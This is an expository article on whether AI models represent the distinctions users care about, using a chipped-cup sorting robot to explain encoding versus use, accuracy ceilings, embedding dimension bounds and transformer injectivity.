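# Checking whether a model can represent the distinctions its users care about

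## What does it mean for a model to represent a distinction?

An AI model can follow an instruction to treat two cases differently only if something inside the model differs between them. Suppose the owner of a household robot asks it to separate chipped cups from whole ones. If both kinds of cup produce the same numbers inside the model that controls the robot, the robot will treat them alike, however the owner words the request. Whether a model represents the distinctions its users care about is therefore a separate question from whether it tends to do what people ask. Work on the first question comes mainly from computer vision, robotics, cognitive science and philosophy.

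Suppose the robot puts a chipped cup among the whole ones. The camera may have been too far away for the chip to show. The image may have shown the chip, but the early stages of the model discarded that information. Every stage may have kept the information, but the part that moves the arm didn't use it. Or the owner may count hairline cracks as chips and never have said so. A closer camera helps if the chip was too small to show, but not if the model already has the information and doesn't use it. A clearer request helps if the owner meant to include hairline cracks, but probably not in the other cases.

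*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. A wrong answer can come from a representation failure, where the model never encoded the evidence it needed, or a utilization failure, where it encoded the evidence but still answered wrongly. The answer alone doesn't show which failure occurred, but the first calls for better image processing, while the second calls for better ways of finding and using the evidence the model has already encoded.

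The cups are only an illustration, and current models can see some chips. In *RobustMAD* (2026), which tests small multimodal models as inspectors of manufactured goods, one model correctly described a large chip with rough, jagged edges on the rim of a bottle.

### From the camera to the gripper

Neural networks compute with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A network consists of layers, each of which takes in vectors and calculates new ones. The vectors at a given layer are the model's representation of the input at that layer. They can be long. In the robot model of the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), the vectors that pass from the VLM to the part that controls the arm hold 2,560 numbers each. An individual number doesn't have to stand for anything a person could name.

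*Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes a three-part design that most VLMs share. A vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A connector then converts these vectors into the form that the language model accepts. The language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each turned into a vector, and it takes in the converted patches the same way, as visual tokens. It processes the visual tokens together with the question and produces the answer. Some connectors keep one vector per patch, while others compress them, for instance by merging the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one. Compression saves computation but adds another point where small details can be lost.

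Token order also matters. In most current VLMs, the image comes before the question, and each token can draw only on earlier tokens. As Veikherman and colleagues point out, the visual tokens therefore contain only information from the image. Asking about chips does not make the encoder process the image again in more detail.

Some developers train the vision encoder from scratch with the language model, and others omit the encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs at equal compute. Encoders trained from scratch did as well as pretrained ones. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, even when the language model was enlarged by the number of parameters the encoder would have had. Reserving some parameters for visual tokens helped, whether those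 parameters were in front of the language model or inside its early layers.

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into robot movement. According to the overview *Physical AI* (2026), almost every current one consists of a VLM's encoder and language model with an action module attached. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studies two such models and describes the VLM as a bottleneck, because the action module receives information about the scene only through the VLM's vectors. If those vectors are the same for both kinds of cup, the action module can't make the arm treat them differently.

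### Distinctions as ways of sorting

The owner's request divides the cups into two groups. Mathematicians call a division a partition when every item belongs to exactly one group. Ellerman (2021), in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, defines a distinction as a pair of items in different groups. For discussing users, it is easier to apply the word to the difference between chipped and whole cups, which covers all such pairs at once.

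A model also sorts cups, whether or not anyone designed it to. Each layer of a model is a function from inputs to vectors, and any function sorts its inputs into groups that give the same output. We can compare the two sortings using four cups: a white whole cup, a blue whole cup, a white chipped cup and a blue chipped cup.

- If the model gives each cup its own representation, its sorting is finer than the owner's. It keeps chipped apart from whole and also keeps white apart from blue.
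- If all four cups get the same representation, the sorting is coarser and the owner's distinction is lost.
- If the model sorts by colour alone, its sorting is neither finer nor coarser. It cuts across the owner's.

It can be hard to notice that a robot is sorting by colour. Sorting this way separates two of the four pairs that join a whole cup to a chipped one, by luck. In a house where all the chipped cups were blue and all the whole ones white, it would separate every such pair, and the robot would seem to sort correctly until a white cup got chipped. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites a well-known similar case, in which an image classifier had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures.

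The owner needs the model to separate any two cups that the owner would separate. In Ellerman's terms, the model's partition must refine the owner's, but the model may also separate cups that the owner would group together.

Taken literally, though, this test is far too easy to pass. Two photographs of the same cup differ slightly in light and angle, so nearly every photograph gets its own vector and the model loses almost no distinctions. In practice, the vectors for chipped and whole cups must differ by more than the vectors vary for reasons unrelated to chips. A distinction counts as lost when the two kinds of case get the same representation, or representations too close to tell apart reliably.

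### Four conditions

Several things have to go right between the chip on the cup and the movement of the arm. They come in this order:

1. The difference survives into the input: the pixels that reach the model differ between a chipped cup and a whole one.
2. The distinction is encoded: some method, however elaborate, could recover it from the representation.
3. The distinction is readable: a simple method, specified in advance, can recover it.
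4. The distinction is used: it changes what the model says or does.

The last three follow a scheme from *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". The scheme also covers whether the information is useful, which depends on the goal. The texture of a maze's walls matters a good deal to a rat looking for a place to climb out, but is irrelevant if the rat is looking for the way through. In the cups example, we know the information is useful because the owner asked about it.

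We can partly calculate whether a distinction **survives into the input**. In the robot experiments of *DIVA* (2026), the cameras recorded at 1920 by 1080 pixels, but the control model received each picture cropped to a square and shrunk to 224 by 224. Suppose the square covers one metre of table. A chip 5 millimetres wide spans about five pixels in the original and about one after shrinking. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the size that Brown and colleagues used, the chip takes up about one of the 196 pixels in its patch. Moving the camera closer, until the square covers 20 centimetres, makes the chip between five and six pixels wide after shrinking, without changing the model.

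General-purpose models shrink pictures too, though less severely. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a 1920 by 1080 image becomes 1456 by 819 on the standard tier for Claude models. That would leave the chip about four pixels wide. On the high-resolution tier, the image fits without resizing.

Processing the picture afterwards cannot bring the detail back. In *RoboTeam* (2026), AI agents controlled robot arms from images of only 128 by 80 pixels and kept notes on what they could no longer do. They noted that enlarging an image adds no resolution. They found workarounds, such as combining several camera views or fitting the known size of a cube to its blurred outline, but these relied on information from outside the single image. A robot has no such prior knowledge about a chip that may or may not be there.

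Even when the pixels differ, the encoder may give both cups nearly the same vectors, so we next need to check that the distinction is **encoded**. This is still a weak condition, because it doesn't limit how hard the distinction can be to recover. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina. The signals leaving the eye carry enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before the object's identity is easy to extract. Similarly, an encrypted file contains the original data, but only someone with the key can recover it. Even if a chip is encoded somewhere in a few thousand numbers, later parts of the model may not be able to extract it.

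Whether a distinction is **readable** depends on the method used to read it. Researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, that adds up the numbers in the representation with fixed weights and checks whether the total passes a threshold. If the probe fails, the distinction may still be present in a more complex form, which later layers may simplify and use. A successful probe shows that the information is easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Baker and colleagues note that experiments have found decodable information with no effect on what the system does.

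To show that a model **uses** a distinction, researchers generally have to change the input or the internal vectors and see whether the behaviour changes. Wulff and Cangelosi did this with robot models by altering the instructions, then measuring both how far the internal vectors moved and how much the change affected the predicted action. They wanted to tell apart models whose representations don't respond to a change and models whose representations shift but whose action module uses only part of the shift. In one of their two models, GR00T N1.7, swapping direction words such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects on the action, though the overall arrangement of the vectors changed comparatively little. A small difference in the representation can evidently have a large effect on behaviour, so the distance between two vectors is a poor guide to whether the model uses the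 distinction between them.

A model can also use a distinction incorrectly. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the view from left to right, another example from Baker and colleagues, still has good information about where a cup is and acts on it, but reaches to the wrong side. Similarly, a robot could respond reliably to every chip but make the wrong response, putting all the chipped cups back on the shelf. Wulff and Cangelosi say their own experiments show whether and where language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the language correctly.

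Philosophers disagree about whether a difference that the model never uses counts as a representation. Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activity in a network represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information in its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion and objects that tying the definition to a particular task makes claims about representation less general. Machine learning researchers commonly use the word more loosely, for whatever a layer computes from its input. This looser sense suits testing better because an experiment can then determine whether the model uses a representation, whereas Harding's definition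 makes use a requirement for being one.

### Shared concepts before shared values

Rane and colleagues use the wolf and the snow in a larger argument about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want. Most discussion of alignment concerns values, but their paper holds that people and machines must share concepts before they can share values. Although people quarrel over values, sometimes violently, they have much in common in how they see the world, and we can't assume they have this in common with a machine.

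In one of their examples, a young child watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believes that the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult may both want to divide the juice fairly and still disagree about how to do it. Talking about fairness will not help much, because the child does not yet have the concept of volume.

Fluent speech doesn't establish that two parties share a concept. Rane and colleagues use a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or any number of other things that fit the same evidence. Rane and colleagues conclude that language is vital to aligning concepts but not sufficient, and that words also need links to the senses and correction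 through interaction. They don't require the concepts to be identical, since two people can understand each other well enough when one hears "apple" and thinks of a sweet red one and the other thinks of a tart green one.

*Concept Alignment* treats shared concepts as a precondition for shared values, but does not claim that the values will follow. For example, a robot that can tell chipped cups from whole ones might still smash both. The paper argues from examples, philosophy and earlier findings in cognitive science and reports no new experiment, though Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had already given a formal version of the claim in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, for machines that infer what people want from their actions.

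It is less clear how human-like a model's concepts have to be. Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, also treat similarity to human representations as a prerequisite for value alignment. But when they tested how well 491 pretrained vision models learned a category from a single example, the most and least human-like models both did better than those in between. So some abilities do not depend on representing things as people do. Sorting the cups also seems to require less than a fully shared concept. A model could sort crockery by features that people have no names for, as long as it separated chipped cups from whole ones and the robot acted on the difference.

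People usually discover that they mean different things by a word when something goes wrong, and then they talk it over. Rane and colleagues want machines to be able to do the same, and *Alignment Games* (2026) offers a framework for revealing such hidden differences while a person and an AI system work together. Such a conversation could well reveal that the owner counts hairline cracks as chips. The robot could then act on the correction only if its model already represents cracked cups differently from sound ones.

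## Why can no instruction restore a distinction the model has lost?

If the robot's vision encoder computes exactly the same vectors for a chipped cup and a whole one, no rewording of the request will make the robot treat them differently.

Let x be the cup, z(x) the representation that the encoder computes from it, and u the instruction. Everything after the encoder amounts to some function f that takes in the representation and the instruction and returns an act:

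act = f(z(x), u)

If z(chipped cup) = z(whole cup), then f receives the same two inputs for both cups and returns the same act. This holds for every u and every f, however large the language model inside f is. If a model chooses its acts partly at random, f returns a probability for each act, and the probabilities are the same for both cups.

The argument assumes that the encoder computes z(x) without access to the instruction, that information about the cup reaches the rest of the robot only through z(x), and that the instruction doesn't depend on which cup is on the table. Any of these assumptions can fail, and if better wording brings back a distinction that seemed lost, at least one of them has.

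*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves a version of this for models like CLIP, which turn an image and a caption into one vector each. These models score how well the two match by taking the inner product of the vectors, which means multiplying their corresponding entries and adding up the results. For example, a text encoder that registers only which words occur gives "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" the same vector. Every image then matches both captions equally well, so the model can only guess between them, no matter how good the image encoder is.

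### The accuracy ceiling

A robot that has lost the distinction can still be right about many cups. Suppose 30% of the cups are chipped. The robot can only call a cup chipped with some probability p, the same for every cup, so

accuracy = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.4p

The best choice is p = 0, which means the robot calls every cup whole and is right 70% of the time. No wording of the instruction can make it more accurate.

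The wording of the instruction can still change p. If the owner adds "when in doubt, set it aside", p might rise to 0.5. The robot would then set aside half the chipped cups and half the whole ones, and its accuracy would fall to 50%. An owner who worries about cut lips might prefer this, or might prefer to set aside every cup. But the robot would be no better at telling chipped cups from whole ones. Someone who counted only the chipped cups it caught could easily mistake the change for an improvement.

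More often, the two groups of representations overlap but aren't identical. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how much they differ. For any set A of representations, some share of chipped cups and some share of whole cups have representations in A. TV is the largest difference between those two shares over all choices of A. It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap.

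Now suppose that half the cups are chipped. A decision rule amounts to choosing a set A and calling a cup chipped when its representation falls in A. Write P(A) for the share of chipped cups in A and Q(A) for the share of whole cups. Then

accuracy = ½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A))

The largest possible value of P(A) − Q(A) is TV, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

As an example, imagine an encoder that reduces each cup to one of three values.

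| Representation | Chipped cups | Whole cups |
|---|---|---|
| Rough rim | 60% | 10% |
| Unclear | 20% | 20% |
| Smooth rim | 20% | 70% |

The best A contains only "rough rim", which gives TV = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and a ceiling of 75%. If only 30% of the cups are chipped, the formula no longer applies, but we can still find the ceiling by guessing the more common kind of cup for each value. That gives 0.18 + 0.14 + 0.49 = 81%, compared with 70% for calling every cup whole.

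Later processing can't raise the maximum accuracy. Suppose a later layer turns each representation into a new one, perhaps using the instruction, and the robot calls a cup chipped when the new representation falls in some set B. The old representations that end up in B also form a set, so a rule that checks for membership in that set has the same accuracy. TV is a maximum over all sets of old representations, so it already covers this rule. If the later layer involves chance, its accuracy is an average over such rules, which can't exceed the accuracy of the best one. This is a case of the data processing inequality.

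Later layers can make a distinction easier to read, so a probe's accuracy can rise from one layer to the next even though the highest accuracy any probe could reach never rises.

The ceiling is hard to measure because representations contain thousands of numbers, and no one can try every set A. A classifier that reaches 80% accuracy on new, balanced examples shows that TV is about 0.6 or more. Failure is much weaker evidence that TV is low, because a better classifier might succeed.

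For models that compare vectors by inner product, Lo gives a version that is easier to compute. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the difference between an image's scores for two captions can't exceed the distance between the caption vectors. Across 14 CLIP-style models on SugarCrepe, a benchmark of altered captions, the average distance in each part of the benchmark had a 0.99 correlation with accuracy on that part. Averaging hides most of the variation between individual captions, so the correlation at that level may be much weaker. Still, the models did worst on swapped captions, where the distances were smallest.

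### Merged states in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, met this problem decades ago. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) divided an agent into a sensory-motor part and a decision part. The decision part receives only the internal state that the sensory part produces. Whitehead and Ballard called it perceptual aliasing when an agent's internal representation doesn't distinguish between different states of the world.

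*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* uses "perceptual aliasing" only for the harmful cases, where situations look the same but call for different responses. Its example is a robot that can see only forwards. Whether the robot should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, which it can't tell from what it sees.

Aliasing interferes with learning as well as acting. Many of these systems estimate how much reward each act will bring in each internal state. If backing up brings a reward in one situation but not in another, and both produce the same internal state, the estimate becomes a blend that is wrong for both. Whitehead and Ballard showed that aliasing destabilizes the usual learning algorithms. They also describe a dilemma in which the agent can't learn a task without representing the relevant features, and can't learn which features are relevant without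 knowing how to do the task.

Merging can also be deliberate. State abstraction means grouping the states of a problem so that it becomes small enough to solve. The standard mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) set out to unify several kinds of state abstraction in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*. If the same act is best in all the merged states, and is worth the same in each, the best plan for the smaller problem is also best for the original.

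Exact abstraction merges only situations that are identical in the relevant respects. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that this doesn't help in environments where no two situations are exactly alike. They therefore studied approximate abstraction, which treats sufficiently similar situations as the same. Photographs of cups also need approximate abstraction.

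Whether a merge is safe depends on the task. A robot trained only to put cups away can merge chipped and whole cups without making mistakes, since both go on the shelf. The merge becomes a problem when the owner asks for only the chipped ones. Training largely determines what a model merges, but users bring tasks that the training didn't cover.

### How many distinctions fit in one vector?

A fixed-length vector can represent only so many of the distinctions a user may want. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit in search engines. An embedding model turns each document into a vector in advance. When a query arrives, the model turns it into a vector too, and the search engine returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with it. Like the robot's picture of the cups, the document vectors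 are computed before anyone has asked for anything.

Suppose there are n documents, and users might want any set of k of them. There are C(n,k) such sets, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Let every vector have length 1 and contain d numbers, so that d is its dimension. Weller and colleagues require a safety margin: for each set S, some query vector u_S must score every document in S at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. They prove that this needs

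d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof shows that the query vectors have to keep their distance from each other, and then counts how many will fit.

1. Take two different sets, S and T. Choose a document i that is in S but not T, and a document j that is in T but not S. Call their vectors v_i and v_j.
2. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities shows that the inner product of u_S − u_T with v_i − v_j is at least 4γ.
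3. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and v_i − v_j has length at most 2. So u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector. The balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
5. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d. The small balls can't take up more room than the large one, so C(n,k) × γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d. Dividing by γ^d and taking logarithms gives the bound.

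With 100 documents, sets of two and γ = 0.1, there are 4,950 possible sets. Log 4,950 is about 8.51 and log 11 is about 2.40, so d must be at least 3.55, which rounds up to 4. The required number of dimensions grows quickly with the set size k. Returning every possible set of 1,000 from ten million documents would take at least 4,257 dimensions at the same margin, and the largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096.

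An earlier version of the paper required no margin. It used sign rank, the smallest dimension in which some arrangement of vectors puts every wanted document on the right side of a threshold, however narrowly. The proof was correct, but mathematicians already knew the sign rank for this problem, and it depends only on k. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 2k + 1 when n is more than three times k. For pairs (k = 2), five dimensions are therefore enough for any number of documents.

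The construction gives each document a different number t and the vector (1, t, t², …, t^2k). A query's score is then a polynomial in t of degree 2k, which can cross zero often enough to be positive at any k chosen documents and negative at all the others. But the scores can be extremely close to zero. For 100 documents and k = 2, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee for this construction is less than one part in a billion, so a small rounding error could erase it. A distinction that slight is lost in practice, so a useful bound needs a margin.

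The number of dimensions actually needed could still be well above the bound. To test this, Weller and colleagues used the correct answers to adjust the document and query vectors directly, without a language model, until every pair of documents ranked highest for its query. For 100 documents they needed more than 18 dimensions, while the bound was 4. They fitted a curve to results like this and extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for all pairs from about 4 million documents, and 4,096 for all pairs from about 250 million.

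Bangachev and colleagues ask instead why vectors of about 1,000 numbers work so well for enormous collections if dimension is such an obstacle. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log n, where n is the number of documents, is enough to almost match the best margin possible with unlimited dimensions, and that a much smaller number is not. For a fixed k, going from a million documents to a trillion therefore only doubles the number of dimensions needed.

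They also repeated the experiment with directly adjusted vectors, using a different training objective, the sigmoid loss. Vectors trained this way separated all the pairs in close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents, and with consistently larger margins. So the figure of 18 and the extrapolations to millions of documents mostly reflect how Weller and colleagues trained the vectors.

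The reply also undercuts the most alarming numbers in the original paper. However many dimensions an embedding has, the largest possible margin for all sets of k is about 1/(2√k), or about 0.016 for k = 1,000. The figure of 4,257 is therefore a lower bound for a margin of 0.1 that no embedding can achieve. Weller and colleagues define the margin slightly differently, but this barely changes the limit when n is much larger than k. Dimension still matters when users want large sets, since the number of dimensions required grows in proportion to k, but it is unlikely to be the obstacle for a handful of distinctions.

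Real models fail long before they reach these limits. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents that list what invented people like and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?". Each query has two right answers, drawn from the same 46 people, who are paired in nearly every possible way. Embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100 results. In a version with only the 46 relevant documents, the best embedding models put fewer than 60% of the right documents in the top two. Directly adjusted vectors can solve that version in 12 dimensions, and the models had up to 4,096, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the failure.

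Other methods did far better. BM25, a standard keyword search, came close to a perfect score, though its score on the small version fell by almost 90% when the researchers replaced words in the documents with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 documents together with the 1,000 queries and answered every query correctly. Because it had the full text, it didn't have to rely on a single vector per document computed in advance.

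Lo also rules out dimension as the reason CLIP-style models confuse "a red car and a blue dog" with "a blue car and a red dog", and attributes much of the confusion to the training objective. The model is trained to score an image's true caption above wrong ones. Wrong captions usually describe something else, so the model can reject them by their words alone, without learning which words go together. If one wrong caption in a thousand were a swapped version of the true one, attending to word pairings could lower the training loss by only about 0.0007, plus a small correction. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on swapped captions, separated such captions better than the other models Lo measured.

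Nested descriptions may face a firmer limit. Suppose an encoder builds a phrase's vector by tagging the vectors of its b parts with their roles and averaging them, then does the same with phrases inside larger phrases. Lo shows that each level of nesting divides the effect of a swap on the final vector by b. With two parts per phrase and 512 dimensions, a common size for CLIP, swaps remained detectable in Lo's simulations only down to the second level. Each further level requires about four times as many dimensions. Encoders that combine phrases differently may avoid this limit.

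### When wording does help

In most VLMs, the question comes after the image and cannot affect the visual tokens. Some models also accept text before the image, and that text can affect the visual tokens. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) tests this effect in two such models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

Song and colleagues gave vision-language models questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?", followed by pictures of coloured shapes. They used a probe to predict from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. The probe did no better than chance in the early layers, but its accuracy rose in the middle and later ones. When the text before the image was empty or only described the objects, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The researchers then extracted the direction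 in which the question had shifted the tokens and added it to the tokens of other objects. In Qwen2.5-VL, this changed the answer to about 60% of counting questions and nearly all yes/no and spatial questions.

The wording also affected how strongly the tokens represented particular properties. "Focus on the shape of each object" strengthened the representation of shape, and the same request about colour strengthened that of colour. These changes affected the output, since the model's confidence in the right answer fell when the researchers froze an object's visual tokens partway through the model.

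The wording had this effect only inside the language model, because the vision encoder had already processed the image without the question. The wording could strengthen information the encoder had passed on, but it couldn't restore anything the encoder had dropped. The same-representation argument therefore applies at the last stage before the instruction enters, which differs between designs.

| Design | What the question can change | What it cannot change |
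|---|---|---|
| Separate image and text encoders, as in CLIP | The final score | The image vector |
| Image first, then question | The text tokens that draw on the image | The visual tokens at every layer |
| Question first, then image, with a vision encoder | The visual tokens inside the language model | The vision encoder's output |
| Question first, then image, with no vision encoder | The visual tokens from the language model's early layers onwards | The pixels |

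Song and colleagues tested only the design in the third row. The last row follows from how encoder-free models work, but it doesn't show that their early layers make good use of the question. Song and colleagues also cite earlier work in which putting text first modestly improved performance on three visual tasks.

Wording also helps when it contains the missing fact. If the owner says "the blue cup is chipped", the robot can set that cup aside without being able to see the chip. The instruction now depends on the cups, which violates one of the argument's premises. The owner has done the inspection, and the robot only needs to tell blue from white. This works well for one cup but badly for a warehouse, where the owner would have to inspect every cup. Telling the robot only that a third of the cups are chipped might change how often it guesses "chipped", but it wouldn't help the robot tell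 which ones are.

An instruction can also lead the robot to collect a better picture. Whitehead and Ballard's agents could take what they called perceptual actions, which changed the set-up of their sensors but left the world as it was. Moving a camera closer to a cup is one such action, and the robot can do it without first suspecting a chip. If two cups look identical from across the table, the robot still has to treat them the same way, but it can do that by looking at both more closely, after which their representations may differ. "Inspect every rim from close up" can therefore succeed where "find the chipped cups" fails, provided the robot can move its camera.

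Zooming in on a stored picture works only if that picture contains more detail than the model received. If shrinking the camera's full-size picture reduced a chip to a single pixel, a tool can recover the chip by cropping the full-size picture, but not by enlarging the shrunken copy.

A second photograph can help even at the same resolution, if its errors are independent of the first's. With the three-valued encoder above and equal numbers of chipped and whole cups, using two independent photographs raises TV from 0.5 to 0.65 and the accuracy ceiling from 75% to 82.5%. Two photographs from the same angle would usually share errors, so the second would add much less.

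### Having a distinction without acting on it

Different representations make different acts possible but don't guarantee them. The function f can ignore the difference between two vectors, and vision-language models often fail to use evidence they have encoded. Better wording may help in such cases, because a different instruction u may lead f to treat the two vectors differently.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues measured this gap in search. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each query in 20 datasets, used the right documents to look for a query vector that would rank those documents first. On nearly every dataset, these vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents on average. Trained query encoders, which had to produce a vector from the query's words alone, rarely retrieved more than 50% and often less than 25%.

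The 95% is a less demanding standard than it looks, because when a query has only one right document, that document's own vector is always a perfect query vector. The figure shows that the documents are distinguishable, but not that their vectors are arranged by anything a user would ask about. In the terms used here, the distinctions are encoded but may not be readable.

LIMIT gives a cleaner comparison, because all 46 relevant people appear in the training examples. After training on some of the queries, one embedding model answered those queries perfectly but retrieved only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries. Another model, which keeps a separate vector for each token, retrieved 99.8%. Wikum and colleagues note that part of the gap may come from how they trained the models, and that better query encoders may exist.

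Wikum and colleagues also prove that training can fail even when a small, good query encoder exists. In their construction, a hidden rule turns the words of a query into a code, and each digit of the code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. Changing a single word can send the search to completely different documents. A small neural network can compute the rule perfectly, but a learner that uses only averages over its training data, as many standard training methods roughly do, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of keywords. An algorithm that examines individual examples can learn the rule quickly. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the task is contrived and may not resemble real searches.

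## Do language models lose distinctions in text?

A chip that covers one pixel of a photograph is easy to lose, but if the owner keeps a written list of the cups, the word "chipped" reaches the language model intact, however long the list is. The distinction could still get lost inside the model. Three results on this point are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different things. A proof that language models keep every difference between prompts is about whether two representations differ at all. A proof that some differences shrink to almost nothing is about whether they differ by more than rounding error. A study reporting that models compress away the finer parts of meaning is about whether the arrangement of the representations matches human judgments.

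### Different prompts get different states

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, in which attention lets each token's vector take in a weighted average of the vectors for that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector in the final layer, called the last-token state. If two prompts had the same last-token state, the model would lose the distinction between them.

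In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that language models almost never give two different prompts the same last-token state. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. If a developer sets a model's parameters at random and then trains it by gradient descent for any finite number of steps, then with probability one, all prompts that fit in the model's context get different last-token states.

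1. Take two different prompts, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states when the model has parameters θ. A transformer combines smooth operations such as multiplication, division and exponentials. This makes h real-analytic, which means that a power series gives its values around every point.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a curve has no area.
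3. h is not zero everywhere, because some parameters do separate the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the last-token state can simply copy that token's embedding, the vector the model assigns to it at the start. If they differ earlier, one attention head can look almost entirely at the first place where they differ.
4. Random parameters therefore give these two prompts the same state with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the same holds for all pairs together.
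5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore doesn't push the parameters into the exceptional set either.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six models. They compared 100,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia, other web text and code, which makes about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to each. They compared 343 billion of the resulting pairs and again found no collision. Their algorithm also recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the states at every position in GPT-2 Small, by trying one token after another until the state matched.

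The theorem has exceptions. If someone gives two tokens identical embeddings, the model can't distinguish prompts that differ only in those tokens. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers in fewer bits, rounds heavily. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after quantizing models' weights to 4 bits, but this leaves the states fairly precise. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the states instead. There were no collisions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 pairs of prompts that collided, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was crude, using a single scale for each layer based on its largest value, so a better method might produce fewer collisions.

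The theorem can't hold exactly on a real computer. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the last-token state contains 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so specifying one takes about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, and some of those prompts must share a state, though nearly all of them are gibberish that nobody will type.

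It is therefore extremely rare for a language model to give two different ordinary texts exactly the same internal state. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the states differ by a useful amount. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to outputs, in which any two different prompts also produce different next-token probabilities. Even so, models give the same answer to many pairs of prompts. The theorem also covers only text. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem, so there is no such guarantee for photographs of cups.

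### Long runs of the same token

Suppose the owner's list has "whole" 300 times and then "chipped", and the owner asks about the last cup. In a similar test, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024, *Transformers need glasses!*) gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. At around 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. When asked to count long rows of ones, it answered "100" far more often than any other number.

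Barbero and colleagues partly attribute these errors to what they call representational collapse. Attention weights add up to one, so each token's share tends to shrink as the text gets longer. For example, an attention head might give equal weight to every token in a text made of ten instruction tokens and a row of ones. If there are 100 ones, together they get 100/110 of the weight, or 0.9091. If there are 101, they get 101/111, or 0.9099. In this range, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can only store values about 0.004 apart. Both shares round to 0.9102, so the head can no longer distinguish 100 ones from 101. A real model has many heads and some information about token positions, so researchers have to measure where the difference disappears.

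The general theorem compares a sequence with the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. If information about position fades with distance, the last-token states of the two sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. This doesn't contradict injectivity, because in exact arithmetic the difference between the states never has to reach zero. But it can become too small for the computer to store.

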